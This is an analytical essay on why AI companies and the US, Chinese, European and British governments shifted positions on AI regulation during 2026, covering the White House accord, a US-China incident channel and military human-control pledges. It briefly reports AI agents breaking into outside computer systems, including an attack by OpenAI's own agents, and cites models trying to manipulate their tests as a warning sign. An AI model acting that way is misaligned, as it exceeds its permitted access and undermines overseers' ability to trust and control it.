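| November 2026 | Anthropic accepts a federal floor | Backlash against its draft, the midterms, its share sale |

Fear of their own models best fits the companies' changes in position in June and September. Anthropic's change came before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, so those incidents cannot have caused it, but the abilities of Mythos Preview could have. OpenAI's change came within two months of an attack by its own agents, under the same leaders who had opposed SB 1047. Both companies also delayed their own work, which is better evidence than an essay because it means losing time in a close race.

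VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting in his essay.

Fear of AI was not enough to make OpenAI accept binding rules in 2024. Altman had signed the public statement on extinction risk the year before, but OpenAI still opposed a fairly mild California bill. Either his fear was weaker then, or he did not think a state law would reduce the danger.

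### State laws, smaller rivals and share sales

OpenAI's wish to avoid stricter state laws explains much of what it did before the summer. Lehane said openly that he wanted to prevent a patchwork of laws, and the company turned to the states after Congress had refused to override state laws. That wish explains less well why, in September, OpenAI endorsed bills that added to the state requirements. The same explanation fits Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden some state laws, but not Amodei's acceptance of a floor in November.

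Sacks argues that large developers want rules that smaller ones can't afford. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they do favour large developers. For example, a hypothetical $20 million a year for audits and reports would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Startups also dispute that revenue thresholds protect them, according to Lawfare. However, Amodei limited his principles to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most of the small custom models that Sacks mentioned. Anthropic's competitors near the frontier, such as Google and Meta, can easily pay for an audit. Sacks's argument would be stronger if the proposed rules covered more small developers.

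Liability is a weak explanation for Anthropic's position, because both its June framework and Amodei's November essay reject any legal protection for companies that comply. A company could still cite a clean audit in court as evidence of care. Liability better explains OpenAI's position, at least in March 2025, when the company asked for protection from state laws in exchange for voluntary tests.

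Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Some readers of Amodei's September essay took it for advertising. A reputation for safety may attract investors, and a company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose known risks. But delaying the next model seems unlikely to please shareholders, and Amodei made his strictest proposals eleven days after the sale. The sale may help explain the timing of the company's statements, but not why its demands became stricter after October. The backlash against the draft and the Democratic victory are more likely reasons for that change.

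### Employees, evaluators and money

In late July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. The letter had 1,224 signatures by thezvi's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, roughly ten times as many as the 2024 letter about SB 1047. Six weeks after the letter, and shortly before Amodei's first essay, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic brought the warnings to a wider public.

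AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. Amodei has described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, because those companies then take more interest in the practice. Employee pressure therefore plausibly contributed to the companies' changes in position in 2026, although a smaller letter had failed to move OpenAI in 2024. This explanation overlaps with fear, since the employees work with the models every day and many signed because the models alarmed them.

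Another test is how the companies act on their promises. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the same access as employees, because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is a commercial version of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, and a law requiring such access would meet the same resistance. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy, which suggests that even a willing company may comply with only the letter of a law.

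Political donations show where AI companies and their leaders stand on regulation more clearly than lobbying reports do. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, but these reports list the subjects discussed, not the company's position on them. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI regulation, four months before it asked for binding tests. Brockman and his wife gave about $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, which campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. A year later he signed a call for limits on superintelligence. If he means it, his next donations should support different candidates.

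## How governments' positions on AI changed

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the same declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a milder text, but in November 2026 President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping would set "joint guardrails". AI models became steadily more capable over this period, so growing fear of the technology cannot by itself explain why American policy changed direction twice. The change of president and the rivalry with China explain more of the shift.

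### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose. The declaration was a voluntary pledge to cooperate. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed a binding executive order. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not limit what companies could build, and a later president could revoke it without Congress, as Trump did on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

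Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, about 60 countries signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI. It contained much less about catastrophe than the Bletchley declaration. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and that excessive regulation could kill a new industry.

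American fear of Chinese competition was rising at the time. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and a week later Trump called it a wake-up call. This may have hardened the American position in Paris, but Trump had already revoked Biden's order by the time he made that remark, and his party had promised to revoke it during the 2024 campaign.

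In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this in February 2026 at the next summit, in New Delhi. Even so, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with Britain, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations.

The United States probably signed the New Delhi declaration partly because its text was softer. The declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI and described its main initiatives as voluntary, so a government that rejects global governance could sign it without contradicting itself. The United States also had a diplomatic reason to sign, having announced a trade deal with India earlier that month. The softer text is a weaker explanation for Britain's signature. Britain had complained that the Paris statement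 was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security. The New Delhi text did little to address either complaint, so Britain more likely signed to follow the United States.

China's decisions to sign AI summit statements do not match the strength of the statements' warnings either. China signed the Bletchley Park statement, which had the strongest warning, did not sign the ministers' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, and signed the statements in Paris and New Delhi. All these statements were voluntary, so signing them did not require a government to change what it or its companies were doing.

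### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

In the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, according to War on the Rocks. That summer, AI agents broke into outside computer systems. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi Jinping's September visit, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency".

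On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) instead reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

The next day the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match almost word for word except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and the White House said both leaders had accepted his term.

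Trump's refusal of guardrails was consistent with his acceptance of the channel, which is a confidence-building measure and doesn't restrict what either country builds. The channel could still be useful, as the 1963 hotline was. The United States used that hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

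Governments depend on companies to tell them about AI incidents, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev knew a good deal about what their own forces were doing. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin pointed out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo in autumn 2026 that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The US agency that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year and its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

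Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten American incidents a year could endanger China. If companies reported half of them to the US government, and it passed on half of those, China would hear of two or three. If a law made companies report 90%, China would hear of four or five. A reporting law would make the channel more useful even if the two governments trusted each other no more than before.

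### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of a new era. The same day he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

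In the accord, the companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the staff who run the controls. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Lee and Hedlin note that this body is developing ways to report breaches and hacking but is not a regulator, and that the accord does not require companies to notify a regulator.

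On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for parts of the accord, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
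- By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor. But each company can still choose its own auditor, and a company that missed every date would break no federal law. The promise about entering other systems closely matches what went wrong in the summer, so the incidents probably affected the accord's contents, but they did not persuade the administration to make it binding.

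Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says that it opened the door to regulation. AP also reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and that he values AI for driving the stock market and for competing with China. By early December the administration had not made the accord law.

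### Trump's guardrails and his fear of second place

Trump gave one of his fullest explanations of his position in an interview with Ross Douthat on CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump* (2026) dates the interview to after the Republican defeat in the midterms. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes his remarks on AI. He said he did not mind guardrails for safety, but "I don't want to put us in a deep second position". He argued that if the United States went without the technology, China would have it, which would be an "unbelievable disadvantage". He also played down the catastrophes that developers warn about, saying, "I think that the risk is not nearly as real as ... they talk."

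In terms of the decision rule given earlier, Trump judged catastrophe unlikely and the loss from a rival's advantage large. Either judgment alone could lead a president to refuse limits. Slightly better evidence of danger will do little to persuade a president who holds both, because such a president starts out expecting limits to prevent little harm and cause a large loss.

One of his reasons was also mistaken. He told Douthat that "China has no guardrails", but Chinese law has regulated public AI services since 2023. If he believed what he said, he was overestimating how much an American rule would favour Chinese companies. Correcting that belief might change his position more than another warning about extinction would.

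Trump does not object to government control of AI companies as such. In the same interview, he claimed that the Justice Department had told the head of one of the big companies to "get ready to go to jail" for doing something bad with AI, and that the executive then completely changed course. He did not name the executive, so the story is hard to check. Such a private threat can stop one company once, but it creates no rule for the others, and the next president need not repeat it.

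Twelve days after the broadcast, Trump, who had returned from meeting Xi in Shenzhen, told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" because the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, but notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

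The announcement was consistent with what Trump had told Douthat. He had said that he would accept guardrails as long as the United States did not fall behind, and guardrails that also bound China would meet that condition. His fear of China had not faded, since he said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". But he seems to have come to think that Xi might accept the same restraint.

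Domestic politics may also have contributed. The president's party had just done badly in elections, and KJZZ reports that a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Of these possible causes, only the outages would have made the technology itself look more dangerous. All of them fell within a few weeks of one another, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered most.

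Trump also set a commercial condition, telling Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). VOA reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", said that "we have to watch it" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A rule that stopped companies from training larger models would probably fail both conditions, but one that required tests might meet them if the United States and China agreed on it directly rather than through an international body.

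### Human control of military decisions

Ahead of Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment "firmly in command". He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would be another confidence-building measure. It could help both countries find dangerous behaviour, but it would not require either to withhold a model that failed a test.

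The two presidents met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The pledge was voluntary and oral, and VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained it.

The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. In its statement after the September summit, Beijing had already said that AI must stay under human control. China had therefore added little to its public position in the two months between the meetings and had not publicly confirmed the part about military action.

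Bessent's phrases "any military decisions" and "major military actions" differ widely in scope. A drone that selected and attacked a single vehicle without human approval would breach a rule about all military decisions, but perhaps not one about major actions. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of a hundred targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

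The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered only nuclear weapons, where neither government wanted autonomy. But both expect autonomy to give their conventional forces an advantage. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an enemy. A strict rule on human control would slow both sides' decisions somewhat, and each would struggle to check the other's compliance, because the same drone can fly with or without an operator's approval.

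Liao supports clear rules on which decisions must stay with people. He fears that commanders under pressure will otherwise come to rely on AI recommendations, and that it may take a catastrophic error to change this. He also thinks researchers have yet to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would struggle to decide which actions count as major.

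The United States could bind itself without waiting for China. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human responsibility and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them. If the administration takes the understanding with Xi seriously, supporting such a bill would be an easy way to show it. The Pentagon would then have to define the terms that Bessent left open.

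Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called Chinese AI models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. The new limits also covered computing power that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

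### China's rules and its suspicion of a slowdown

China accepted binding rules on AI earlier than the United States did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services, and services able to influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. The rules respond largely to the first concern, which other governments do not share, and they treat a chatbot's criticism of the party as a serious failure even if it endangers nobody.

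More recently, China's rules have moved closer to frontier safety. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has called for safety testing, monitoring of model behavior, and safeguards against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin. The government has also sent officials from the regulator and the state planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. These visits are better evidence of concern than a summit speech would be, because limits would slow China's own companies and the government did not need the visits to impress foreigners. But it had not set a limit when Lee and Hedlin wrote.

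China also lacks a single authority for AI safety. Lee and Hedlin describe powers spread over several ministries and agencies, some with too few technical experts, while the best experts work in research institutes that cannot compel a company to open its models. The AI company Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers could publish green models in full and release yellow ones in stages to vetted researchers, but would have to hold red ones back until a review was complete. If the government made the scheme compulsory, it would be a binding limit on open-weight models, which Chinese companies have used to win customers abroad.

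China has supported global AI governance more warmly than the United States has. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025. Both proposals emphasised equal access to the technology, which China has good reason to want because it is under American chip controls. Neither included a cap on frontier models, so we cannot infer from them whether China would accept one.

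China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Both had reason to be suspicious, because the essay also said that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales.

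Even if China trusted American motives, it would have another reason to dislike a slowdown. Trump says that China is about a year behind. If both countries stopped at their present level, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the missile freeze proposed in 1964, and agreed to limits after it had caught up. An equal pause would be more acceptable to China if the United States eased its chip controls in return, but the United States tightened them shortly before the Shenzhen meeting.

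The Chinese government does not seem to regard every safety talk as an attempt to hold it back. Two days after Amodei published his essay, and a day after the foreign ministry's statement, the former ambassador to Washington, Cui Tiankai, told a security conference in Beijing that there was a "growing need" for cooperation on AI. China then agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. It has so far accepted talks that leave its companies free to catch up and criticised a proposal that would have slowed them. Either suspicion of containment or self-interest could explain this pattern. An offer to limit American and Chinese developers equally while relaxing the chip controls would help show which motive matters more, since a self-interested government would be more inclined to accept it than a suspicious one.

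### Europe's law, Britain's missing bill and a treaty

The European Union has gone furthest in setting binding limits on AI. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. In August 2026, a year after these duties took effect, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act does not cap a model's size or ability.

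The original 2021 proposal did not contain these duties. Legislators added them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy. All three wanted to avoid burdening European developers, and France and Germany each had a promising AI developer. New awareness of general-purpose AI therefore helped to add the duties to the law, though fear of losing an industry led to weaker duties.

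Concern about competitiveness has since become more influential. In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies and several governments had complained about the burden and about missing technical standards. The EU left in force the duties for frontier models, the systems that its rivals most want to build. Few European companies build such models, so those rules were easier for Europe to keep.

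Britain has moved away from its early promises. It hosted the Bletchley Park summit, and the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In early 2025, British newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy still listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law. The prime minister has proposed a global pact on human control of AI, which, unlike a British law, would need other countries' agreement.

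The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council members, and the United States has not ratified it. Its parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence. During the negotiations the United States resisted applying the same obligations to private companies, and the final text lets each government choose how to deal with them. This concession made it easier for the Biden administration to sign, but together with the defence exclusion it means the treaty would do little to restrain a race between companies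 or armies.

### Two readings of 2026

| Date | Step | Who accepted it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | US, China, UK, EU and others | Voluntary pledge |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | EU | Binding limit, with fines from August 2026 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | US, China, UK and others | Voluntary pledge |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | US and China | Confidence-building measure |
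| September 2026 | White House accord | US government and six companies | Voluntary pledge |
| November 2026 | Human role in military decisions | US and China, by Bessent's account | Oral voluntary pledge |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | US and China, by Trump's account | Intention without a text |

Optimists can read the steps between Washington and Beijing as the beginning of a regime. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was unnecessary at that stage. In her view, Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would allow further work. By late November both had done so in general terms. In less than two months, Trump had also gone from wanting to leave AI alone to announcing joint guardrails.

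Cold War history gives this reading some support. War on the Rocks describes a progression from the 1963 hotline to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the superpowers agreed in 1987 to set up, and then to the use of those centres for cyber crises from 2013. But the agreement on the centres came 24 years after the hotline, and none of these measures limited a weapon. The test ban soon followed the hotline, but the hotline is unlikely to have caused it, because the ban came out of much older negotiations.

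The other interpretation is that the two governments chose these steps because the steps don't restrain anyone. Bessent came close to saying this when he defended the military understanding as unrelated to competition. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week, and China's public position on human control barely changed. Neither government has offered to let the other inspect anything.

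Joining an agreement that demands so little is weak evidence of how afraid a government is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the incident channel would avert an expected harm of 0.5 and bring an expected loss of 0.1, while a cap on training runs would avert 6 and bring a loss of 8. A government would accept the channel and refuse the cap. A government that thought the danger was only a quarter as large would put the averted harms at 0.125 and 1.5, and it would make the same choices. Washington and Beijing's acceptance of the channel therefore doesn't show that either has become more afraid of AI.

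The restrictions adopted so far support the second reading more than the first. The EU unilaterally accepted binding duties for frontier models, and China adopted its domestic rules, without asking for anything from a rival. On joint restraint, the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in ways that neither has defined.

Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a step between talks and a cap on AI progress. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she argues that the two countries should negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it may advance. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or in attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If these signs appeared, developers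 would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work. She thinks this could work without trust if each side had a good enough chance of detecting cheating by the other and could impose serious enough consequences for it.

Her scheme requires less at the start than a cap does, because a government that expects the warning signs to be far away gives up nothing when it signs. The scheme would suit Trump, who thinks developers exaggerate the danger, as well as a government that expects the signs soon. But many of the signs would appear inside companies' laboratories, where inspectors could also learn how a rival builds its models. The leading side would probably reach the warning signs first, and it would also have the most to hide from inspectors.

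The two governments could show which reading is right by putting the guardrails in writing, requiring their companies to report incidents, or agreeing on a way to check each other. They could start from Bessent's programme for the dialogue, which includes an exchange of test methods. Officials expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but as of early that month neither government had published a text for them to sign.
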